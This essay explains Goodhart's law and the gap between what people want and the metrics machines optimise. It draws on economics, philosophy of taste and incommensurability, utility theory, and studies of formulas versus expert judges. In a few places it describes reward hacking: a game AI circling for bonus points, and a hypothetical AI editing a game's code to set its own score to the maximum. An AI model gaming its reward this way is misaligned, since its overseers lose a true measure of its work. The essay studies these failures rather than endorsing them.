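# What people mean by good performance and what machines optimise

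## Aims, metrics and optimisers

Many computer systems choose things on people's behalf, such as the next song, the order of a news feed, or the mix of shares in a pension. To choose, a system needs a number that ranks the options, and its designers have to supply one. Its users seldom have a number in mind. They want a good playlist or a sound investment, and what they mean by good depends on their taste, their circumstances, and things they would never think to mention. Often the number matches their wishes closely enough for the system to be useful. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied why it sometimes doesn't. Much of their work goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It also matters a great deal in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

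### A playlist and a portfolio

Suppose a music service's software picks songs to maximise the time each subscriber spends listening. A subscriber asks it for something good to cook to. She wants songs she likes, with a few she has not heard, in an order that does not jar. She would rather have no swearing while the children are in the kitchen, and she never wants to hear the song from her first wedding again. She would also like to find a band she still cares about next year. When dinner is ready, she wants to switch the music off. The software's score is the number of minutes she listens, so it would score higher if she left the music on.

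Now take an investment fund that a computer manages to get the highest return for the risk. A common way of writing that down is the Sharpe ratio: the fund's average return above a safe rate, such as the interest on short-term government debt, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, which measures how widely it swings. In symbols,

Sharpe ratio = mean(R − R_f) / sd(R − R_f),

where R is the fund's return and R_f the safe rate. A fund that averages 8% a year while the safe rate stays at 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, scores 0.5. So does a fund that averages 5.5% with a standard deviation of 5%.

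The customer has other concerns. He wants enough to live on when he retires, and some of the money sooner if his roof needs replacing. He could tolerate a bad year, but not in the same year that he loses his job. He may prefer not to own tobacco companies. He cares about what is left after tax and fees. Two funds with identical ratios could suit him very differently, and the formula would not show the difference.

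The *aim* is what the subscriber and the investor want, including what they have not said or could not say. A *metric* is a quantity that someone can compute to score performance, such as minutes played, songs skipped or the Sharpe ratio. The *objective* is the metric that designers build or train a machine to maximise. A company may track forty metrics while its software maximises one. A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for an aim because the two usually go together. Listening time is a proxy for enjoyment because people mostly play more of what they like. The *optimiser* is whatever pursues the chosen metric. Here it is a program, but it could also be a sales team on commission.

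Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, formalise the relation between a goal and its metric. Let s be a possible state of affairs, such as a playlist. The true goal gives it a value G(s), and the metric gives it a value M(s). Whoever is choosing does not know enough to act on G, so they use M and accept only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c is one way to increase *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard someone searches or selects for a high score. Picking the top scorer from ten million playlists applies much more pressure than picking it from ten. This matters because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the trouble a proxy causes depends on how much power goes into optimising it, and AI supplies a lot of power.

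Some optimisers learn how to behave instead of searching a list. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech given as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) contrasts two kinds of training. In supervised learning, a system usually learns to predict, for instance to read handwritten numbers, by reducing the error between its answers and the correct ones. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns to act. The system tries something, a reward function returns a number, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. If the music service worked this way, its software would play a song, the log would record how long the person listened, and over millions of trials the software would increasingly make the choices that kept people listening. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to work out in advance how to keep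 people listening, but this also means that nobody has approved the ways the system finds to do it.

### Why loose instructions work between people

People can make vague requests of each other because the listener fills in what the speaker leaves out. A friend asked to "put on something good" knows that it is dinner time and who is coming, notices if someone winces at the second track, and asks if she is unsure. A full version of the request would run to many pages and still leave things out. Similarly, an employee whose manager tells him to cut costs knows not to cancel the fire insurance. If he did, most people would blame him rather than the wording of the instruction. Workers with a grievance have long understood how much employers rely on this kind of judgment. In a work-to-rule, they slow work drastically by following the rulebook exactly.

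A machine with a fixed objective has no such background. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared automatic machinery to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what the wisher asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener expected bad results in reality too, wherever two parties "essentially foreign to each other" work together and one has told the other only part of the purpose.

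Norbert Wiener's 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. It also describes a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. People still cite the article for its warning that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

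Speed matters to the argument because the owner of a slow machine can correct a bad purpose before it does much harm. Wiener worried that with a fast machine, people might understand the problem only after the damage was done. The factory and the war game were still hypothetical, but he had some evidence that machines could outperform their makers. Draughts programs of the time learned by reviewing past games and re-weighting the factors they used to judge a move. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them.

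Later machines differ less from a human listener. A modern chatbot asked for dinner music will guess at a lot of unstated context, and Hall attributes ChatGPT's popularity to researchers' success in bringing its responses closer to human preferences. But those researchers still had to train the system on some objective, so the difficulty of writing down what people want moves from the user's request to the training.

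### Three ways to go wrong

When an automated system disappoints, people tend to say that "the algorithm" failed. They could mean any of at least three different faults, and fixing one can make another worse.

Hall distinguishes two ways a system can go wrong. In *model failure*, the system does not do what its designers asked. Hall's example is an image-recognition network that researchers fooled in 2014. They altered the pixels of a panda photograph imperceptibly, and the network labelled it a gibbon with extremely high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices might flip a trading system from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. In *misspecification*, the system does what its designers asked, but the request was a mistake. Hall illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the owner of a paperclip factory has a superintelligent machine maximise production. Output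 soars, which pleases the owner, but the machine goes on to convert the universe into paperclips. A more modest example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI trained to maximise its score circled endlessly, picking up bonus points.

The remaining fault is in measurement, since even a sensible metric can be recorded wrongly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in the most damaging storms because the wind exceeds what the gauges were designed for. Similarly, a music service overcounts listening when a phone plays all afternoon in an empty kitchen.

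| Fault | In the music service | In the fund | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Its picks make people switch off, and listening time falls | Its forecasts are poor, and so is its return for risk | Better data, training and testing |
| Misspecification | Listening time rises, and subscribers wish they had spent the evening otherwise | The ratio is high, but the customer cannot get the money out when he needs it | A different objective, or limits on how the system may pursue it |
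| Bad measurement | The log counts hours that nobody heard | Out-of-date prices make the holdings look steadier than they are | Better records |

An engineer who mistakes a misspecified goal for a model failure will improve the model, which will then deliver more of the wrong thing. Hall draws a similar lesson from the paperclip example, that enormous computing power can serve a very narrow goal and that intelligence alone does not correct the goal. Someone diagnosing a real system would do well to check the records first, then ask whether the true score is high, and only then whether the customer is happy with the results.

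The boundaries between the three are not always clear. Hall notes that an AI trained on a game score might, in an extreme case, alter the game's code and set its score to the maximum. One could call that bad measurement, since the score no longer measures play, or misspecification, since the designers rewarded the score when they wanted skill. Hall classes it, along with the endless loop, as *reward hacking*. Misspecification is the hardest of the three to catch beforehand. By Hall's definition people recognise it in hindsight, and a customer may not realise he cared about something until a system harms it.

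### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks adopted targets for the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

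At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so earlier data become misleading. Goodhart regards his law as somewhat broader because it also covers the people doing the controlling. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore it when they see others manipulating the result.

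The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has the better claim to priority. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Goodhart described how a number stops being informative, and Campbell added that pursuing the number also damages what it measures. One of his examples concerns American police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. These confessions improved the statistics but made justice worse. Campbell took such cases seriously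 but admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

The wording most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern had examination results in mind. The more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Her wording is a much better slogan than the original, but it drops the words "tend to" and so turns a tendency into a rule without exceptions. Neither Goodhart's evidence nor Campbell's supports a rule that strong.

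Writers on AI have since replaced Goodhart's "control" with "optimisation". *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives the standard definition, which is that a proxy under "optimization pressure" will stop being a good proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *Goodhart effect* for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, ranging from statistical noise to deliberate gaming.

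Nearly half a century after his Sydney paper, Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). It models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to undoctored data about one group of people, then applies it to a later group who know the formula and can doctor their data at a cost. A lender scoring loan applicants is in roughly this position. If the statistician takes the new data at face value, the predictions are too high. A statistician who knows what doctoring costs can adjust the formula to allow for it and predict as well as with undoctored data. The people being scored still doctor their data, at their own expense and to no effect.

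## What a stated metric leaves out

The lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model can eventually check his formula, because borrowers either repay or default. A music service has no such record of whether a playlist was good. Its designers have to decide in advance what will count as good, and several philosophers have argued that nobody can spell this out completely. Some think people know more about good performance than they can put into words. Others think the things people value cannot all be measured on one scale. A machine might overcome the first difficulty and still face the second.

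### Skills that people cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. A cyclist can ride well even with a wrong theory of balance. She attends to the road and relies on dozens of small movements without attending to them, and if she concentrated on them she would lose the knack. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and thought it was part of skilled judgement generally. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have practised applying it to patients. Faces are even harder to put into words, because almost any description of a person fits millions of others, yet his friends recognise him at a glance. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which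 a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among several.

Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully describe. A teacher mostly points to examples, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common, which the teacher could not tell him. Similarly, a subscriber who asks a music service for "more like these three songs" leaves the service to work out what the songs have in common.

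Polanyi conceded that studies of movement can identify some of what a skilled person does, though never all of it. An experiment he cites suggests he could have conceded more. Hefferline and his collaborators found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. These people could not have described their skill, but the experimenters could observe the twitch by amplifying its electrical current a million times. Tacit knowledge therefore limits what designers can learn by asking people what they want, but what people cannot describe may still be measurable.

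### Rules and new cases

John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes a stronger claim about moral judgement, which philosophers call *uncodifiability*. Suppose a thoughtful adult tries to reduce her view of how to live to a set of rules. McDowell thinks that however subtle the rules are, she will meet cases where applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong. This can happen without her changing her mind, because her view never fitted a universal formula. She may miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble, and on another occasion do something that upsets a friend because someone else has a right to it. To settle such cases in advance, she would need a ranking of her concerns that covered every possible situation. Instead, she has an ability to see which fact about a situation matters most.

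This raises the worry that her judgements may not be consistent at all if no rule connects them. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he had written ruled this out, and saying "I'm adding 2 each time" wouldn't have ruled it out either, since he could have meant that differently too. So even in arithmetic, people agree only because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell concludes that moral judgement is no worse off for relying on that shared sense openly. Pupils learn moral judgement from a few examples, with some talk about why each was the thing to do, and then they manage new cases. He thinks it would be more mysterious if they had guessed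 a hidden formula from so little teaching.

The argument from Wittgenstein removes an objection to uncodifiability but does not prove that uncodifiability is true. Judgements can be consistent even if nobody has a formula for them, but a formula might still exist. To argue that none does, McDowell relies on the experience of watching rules fail, and says that codifying a mature moral outlook should seem "quite implausible" to an unprejudiced eye. Anyone who has drafted rules for a school or a club will know the experience, but it does not prove that a moral outlook cannot be codified.

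Generalisations about smaller matters than morals also have exceptions. A subscriber who otherwise never wants to hear the song from her first wedding may want it on the night her sister comes round to laugh about the marriage. McDowell accepts Aristotle's view that good generalisations about conduct hold for the most part, and a metric that held for the most part would often be worth having. The harm done by the exceptions depends on how often the system encounters them.

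### Taste and its judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume agreed that beauty lies in the mind of the beholder but denied that taste is only a matter of what each person happens to like. If it were, a designer could record people's likes and have nothing further to get right. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

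Hume points out that the two men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had ever emptied the cask. Finding the key only made it possible to convince the people who had laughed. He gives the same role to the rules of art, which are general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. The rules help to win an argument with a bad critic, but a good critic could tell good art from bad before anyone wrote them down.

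Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense and delicate perception, who have practised and compared widely, and who have put aside their prejudices. He admits that it is awkward to say who these critics are, but answers that this is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other.

One of Hume's own examples shows how hard that can be. He thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Bunyan now has far more readers than Addison. Hume could reply that time has corrected a prejudice of his age, since he regarded lasting admiration as the best evidence of merit. But a service choosing tonight's songs cannot wait a century for that evidence. A score based on first listens would be quicker, but it would tend to favour the florid works that Hume said please at first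 and soon pall.

Even perfect critics would not settle every difference in taste. Hume says a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He calls such preferences innocent and says "there is no standard, by which they can be decided". A single ranking of books for everybody would therefore be a mistake, and a ranking for one reader would need revising as he aged.

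Immanuel Kant gave a more radical account in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In what he called determining judgement, a person already has a rule and decides whether a case falls under it, as a customs officer does when he works out which tariff applies to a cargo. In reflecting judgement, the person has a case but no rule to apply. Calling something beautiful is a reflecting judgement. The speaker expects others to agree, but she cannot prove her point by listing the thing's features, so they have to look or listen for themselves.

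Kant argued earlier, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that even people with plenty of rules need judgement. Someone has to recognise that a rule applies, and if that required a second rule, applying the second would require a third. A doctor can know all the rules of pathology and still misapply them.

Computers appear to escape this regress because they can apply rules without judging anything, but only after somebody has turned the world into the quantities that the rules mention. For example, one designer might count thirty seconds of play as a listen, and another might reasonably decide otherwise. Neither philosopher shows that the designer's choice must be bad. Hume's standard also requires judges who are more consistent than many experts have been in experiments.

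### Two films and no common scale

Even if the designers could learn everything a person knows about what she likes, they would still want to express it as a score. One argument holds that some preferences have the wrong structure for that. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument and credits the philosopher Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. Her main example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy, but the argument works equally well with films.

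A woman is choosing between *Tokyo Story*, a quiet drama about ageing parents, and the farce *Some Like It Hot*. She knows both well. One is more moving and the other is funnier, and after some thought she judges that neither is the better film. Now she learns that the cinema has a slightly cleaner print of *Tokyo Story*. She would certainly rather see the clean print than the scratched one. Yet this does not make *Tokyo Story* better than *Some Like It Hot*. Write T for the scratched *Tokyo Story*, T+ for the clean one and S for *Some Like It Hot*. The argument runs:

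1. Neither T nor S is better than the other.
2. T+ is better than T.
3. T+ is not better than S.
4. Therefore T and S are not equally good either, because anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.

No ordinary score can reproduce these judgements. If T and S had different scores, one would be better, which contradicts the first step. If they had the same score, then T+, which scores higher than T, would also score higher than S, which contradicts the third step. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes more generally that when neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, numbers cannot represent how they are related, even if the numbers only show their order.

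An engineer could make a single score fit all the judgements by ignoring small differences, so that one film counts as better only if it leads by more than 1 point. Scores of 0 for T, 1.5 for T+ and 0.75 for S would then work. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce studied orderings of this kind in the 1950s. This method fails if the cinema makes a second small improvement, perhaps to the sound, and the choice is still unsettled. Each improvement has to add more than 1 point, so the twice-improved film scores above 2. No score for *Some Like It Hot* can be within 1 point of both that film and the original at 0.

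Two scores work better, one for how moving a film is and one for how funny. A film counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. The clean print is then better than the scratched print, and neither is better than the farce. But a machine that must pick one film also needs a rule for weighing one score against the other, which the woman has not given.

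### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

Perhaps one film is better, or they are exactly equal, and the woman cannot tell which. Comparing very different things is difficult, so her verdict that neither is better may be a mistake. Chang answers with a case where such ignorance is implausible. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. There seems to be no hidden fact about which drink tastes better *to her*.

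For cases where people have no such authority, Chang offers a more abstract argument. It starts with a legal career that is worse than a philosophical one, and the lawyer's salary rises a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither worse nor better. It cannot be equally good, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are a dollar apart. The argument is valid, but a defender of the ignorance view can reject the premise by saying that one particular dollar does make the difference and nobody knows which. That claim is odd, but people who think about vague words like "heap" have accepted odder ones.

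The word "better" may itself be vague. John Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* compares it with "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, some definitely are not, and others are borderline. One way to analyse this is to list the ways of making the word precise, which Broome calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. *Tokyo Story* is the better film on some sharpenings of "better" and not on others, so neither answer is definitely true.

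Chang replies that people treat the two kinds of case differently. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness and somebody has to classify him, tossing a coin is acceptable, but it is not an acceptable way to settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. People who disagree about that still have something to argue over when they know all the facts. Chang concludes that such pairs stand in a fourth relation, beyond better, worse and equally good, which she calls *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo can still be compared, since Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and it is hard to believe that improving the sculptor little by little would at some point make comparison impossible.

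Broome used to argue from a general principle, roughly that if X is definitely not redder than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not redder than X, then Y is definitely redder. He now accepts that the philosopher Luke Elson has found a counterexample, though a contrived one, so this part of his case is weaker. He still prefers vagueness because it allows for degrees. As the farce improves, it should become gradually more reasonable to choose it over the drama, and the sharpenings on which it is better become more numerous. If it is definite that neither film is better and that they are not equally good, it is less clear what is changing.

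Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the meaning of comparative words rules out Chang's fourth relation. On their view, if two things can each be assessed for some quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. They treat this as part of the logic of words like "more" and "better", along with the principle that if the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, the soup is better than the dessert. Apparent exceptions may come from using a word in two senses. They suggest it sounds absurd to ask whether a cup of coffee is at least as good as the latest Star Wars film because no single sense of "good" that covers both comes readily to mind. The woman at the cinema might likewise be switching between a good film and a good night out. Switching senses would explain some cases, but not the coffee and the tea, where the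 question is only which tastes better to her.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but designers can act before they do. If the problem is ignorance, a correct score exists and better research might find it. If it is vagueness, many rankings are acceptable, and a designer who picks one has decided something that the user's wishes left open. If the films are on a par, every ranking adds something false. In all three cases, a service that ranks one film above the other with great confidence misdescribes its customer.

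### Settling for good enough

The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that people usually look for the best option. In papers from the 1950s, he argued that they lack the information and computing power to find it, so they set a level that would satisfy them and search until something reaches it. He called this *satisficing*. A person selling a house, for example, decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. The seller raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

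On this account, someone who asks for a good film for tonight wants one that is good enough, and a service that searches a million titles for the best one is doing something she didn't ask for. Satisficing also makes the lack of a common scale less of a problem. She can want a film that is funny enough, under two hours and suitable for a twelve-year-old without knowing how much funnier it would have to be to make up for an extra twenty minutes. Both films in the earlier example might meet these requirements, in which case either would do.

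Economists often reply that satisficing is optimising under another name. Searching takes time, so the best policy is to stop when further search is no longer worth the effort. This reply works if the searcher knows how good the remaining options are likely to be. Simon argued that people often do not know this, and that working out the best time to stop can be harder than the original choice. A bigger problem for designers is that thresholds are metrics too. Somebody has to define "funny enough", which brings back all the problems with tacit knowledge. A satisficing system does at least depend less on an exact definition, because it stops once a film meets the threshold instead of continuing to search for films that score extremely well as funny but barely resemble comedies.

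### What the representation theorem proves

The best reply to all these doubts comes from mathematics. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if she were maximising a single number. The preferences are over gambles, such as a 30% chance of one film and a 70% chance of another, with a certain outcome as the limiting case. In their usual modern form, the axioms for any gambles L, M and N are these:

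- **Completeness.** She likes L at least as much as M, or M at least as much as L, or both, in which case she is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
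- **Independence.** She likes L at least as much as M exactly when she likes "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as much as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every p above 0.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number, and she likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. One can build it by scoring her favourite film 1 and her least favourite 0. A third film's score is then the chance of the favourite at which she likes a gamble between those two exactly as much as the third film. If that chance is 70%, the third film scores 0.7.

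The theorem lets her wishes be as subtle as she likes. She can care about the order of the songs, the mood of her guests and the morals of the composer, because the description of an outcome can include all of these. An objector therefore has to show which axiom she breaks, not just that her aim is rich, has many parts or depends on context. There is also an argument that breaking the axioms is foolish, and Broome describes the simple version for transitivity. Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will swap X for Y, then Y for Z, and end up with something she likes less than what she started with.

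Completeness is the axiom that people's tastes most plausibly violate, and von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that people may be unable to compare some alternatives. If Chang is right about the two films, the woman neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Chang concludes that standard utility functions may be unable to model such preferences. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw controversial conclusions about preference and choice from their principle about comparatives, and they acknowledge that critics may see these conclusions as further reason to reject it.

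An economist may say that the woman reveals her preference when she finally sees one of the films, but an example of Broome's casts doubt on whether choices reveal preferences. He adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. One day the student could travel fairly safely, and he chooses to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he chooses to go. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they leave him with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. Read as preferences, his choices put staying above the safe journey and the dangerous journey above staying, yet he obviously prefers the safe journey to the dangerous one. These preferences form a circle, so no utility function can represent them. Broome thinks that the student must have gone wrong on one of the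 two days. There may be no fact about which, but either way his choices are a poor record of what he wants.

The other axioms raise fewer problems here. A few philosophers reject transitivity for "better than", and experiments since Maurice Allais's in the 1950s have found that many people violate independence when large sums are at stake, but neither matters much to someone choosing music for dinner.

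Suppose her preferences do meet all four axioms. A utility function then exists, but possibly nobody can write it down. The order of songs matters, so the outcomes are whole playlists, and there are about 8 × 10^59 ways to arrange twenty songs chosen from a thousand. The function assigns a number to each one. The proof doesn't guarantee a formula shorter than the complete table of these numbers, and its only method for filling in the table is to ask her. The theorem shows that numbers can represent what she wants, but it doesn't help a designer who needs those numbers soon. The designer's metric, minutes listened, may be nothing like her utility function.

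### Learning what nobody can state

Designers can avoid part of this difficulty by training a machine on examples instead of writing the function down. They can show it thousands of songs that a subscriber loved or skipped and have it adjust itself until its predictions match. McDowell's pupils learn from examples too. Recognising faces was one of Polanyi's main examples of something people do without being able to say how, and software trained on photographs now does it at airport passport gates without anyone having stated the rule. The arguments from tacit knowledge and uncodifiability therefore count much more against metrics that somebody writes out than against machines in general. Later sections describe how engineers train systems on people's ratings, and what goes wrong.

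As the pupil who wrote 1004 shows, any finite set of examples fits many different ways of going on. McDowell thinks human pupils mostly go on as their teachers would because they share a common nature and way of life. A machine has only as much of that as its training has given it. It could agree with a listener about every song in the test, then rate two songs from an untested kind of music as similar when no human would. More varied examples make this less likely but don't rule it out.

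Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that no machine will ever have general human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not represent. Enthusiasts often cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith usefully point out that this does not guarantee that training on finite data will ever find the right network. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result has the same limit, because proving that something exists does not show that it can be found.

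Their step from "not guaranteed" to "impossible" is much less convincing. They say that human brains, which they regard as physical systems, respond well to new situations without preparation. Brains also have only a finite past to learn from. If brains can cope with a changing world, change alone does not show that machines never will.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which is what computers do and can be extraordinarily good at. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. Someone with judgement cares whether her picture of a situation is true, and takes responsibility for acting well in it. Cantwell Smith claimed that the systems of the time lacked judgement, but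 not that machines could never have it.

The distinction doesn't help much in predicting which system will choose better songs. A reckoning machine might match a good judge on every case anyone tries, and most subscribers would not mind that it did not care. The distinction matters more when the recorded hours don't reflect actual listening, as with the phone left playing in the empty kitchen. A person who wanted to know whether anyone enjoyed the music would exclude those hours, but a system trained to increase recorded hours would count them unless someone had foreseen the problem.

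Learning the score from examples does not solve the problem of the two films either. A recommender that predicts one score per film still has to place *Tokyo Story* above *Some Like It Hot*, below it, or in an exact tie that a cleaner print of either film would break. To respect the woman's judgement, the system would have to keep more than one score per film, or show her both films and let her choose.

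## When a formula does better than a judge

A person may know more about good performance than any metric captures and still choose worse than someone who just follows the metric. Psychologists have tested this since the 1920s, mostly on forecasts, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or how well a student will do. Forecasts are easier to score than playlists because we eventually see who was right.

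### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early tests in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and decides on a forecast. In statistical prediction, a clerk gets the forecast by putting the facts into a table or an equation.

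The oldest study concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Accounts differ on whether the prison psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess at predicting who would succeed. The psychiatrists were no better at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided, whereas Burgess's count produced a prediction for every man.

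The facts that go into a formula can be quite subjective. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electric shock treatment. One item was a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an anal or an oral character. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists identified 52%. Giving experts extra information did not reliably make them better than a formula either. In a study of predicting college grades, counsellors had an interview, a personality test and an eight-page form on each student, while the equation had only an aptitude score and the school record. The counsellors were roughly as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate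 for men.

Meehl found about 20 such studies. He scored one for the clinicians, but a critic corrected an error in it, after which the statistical method had done at least as well in all of them. William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the experts were clearly more accurate in just under 6%, and the two were about equal in 48%. A clear difference meant a gap of roughly ten percentage points, such as 60% of forecasts correct against 50%. A separate review in 2006 covered 48 comparisons and found that the formulas did better in 52% and the experts in 10%.

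The most common result was therefore a draw. But in most of the 136 studies the experts had information that the formula lacked, and in none did the formula have information that the experts lacked. A draw is therefore a weak defence of the experts, particularly as Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which clinicians excelled, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, and experience and training made little difference.

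### Adding up without weighing

The formulas that beat judges were often crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how crude they could be. A *proper* linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best fit past outcomes. An *improper* one gets its weights in some other way. The simplest is to put all the facts on a common scale, with higher numbers always pointing to a better outcome, and weight them equally.

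The table gives the correlation between forecasts and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes summarises. A correlation of 0 means the forecasts were useless, and 1 means they lined up perfectly with the outcomes.

| Forecast | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
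| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The scores for random weights are averages over 10,000 models whose weights had the right sign but were otherwise random, and even these averages beat the judges. The admissions committee's score is unreliable because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students, but the other studies were larger and found the same pattern. Fitted weights did much better than equal weights in the first study, which had 861 patients, but worse in the others, which had about a hundred students each. With so little data, fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample. Equally weighted portfolios are hard to beat for a related reason.

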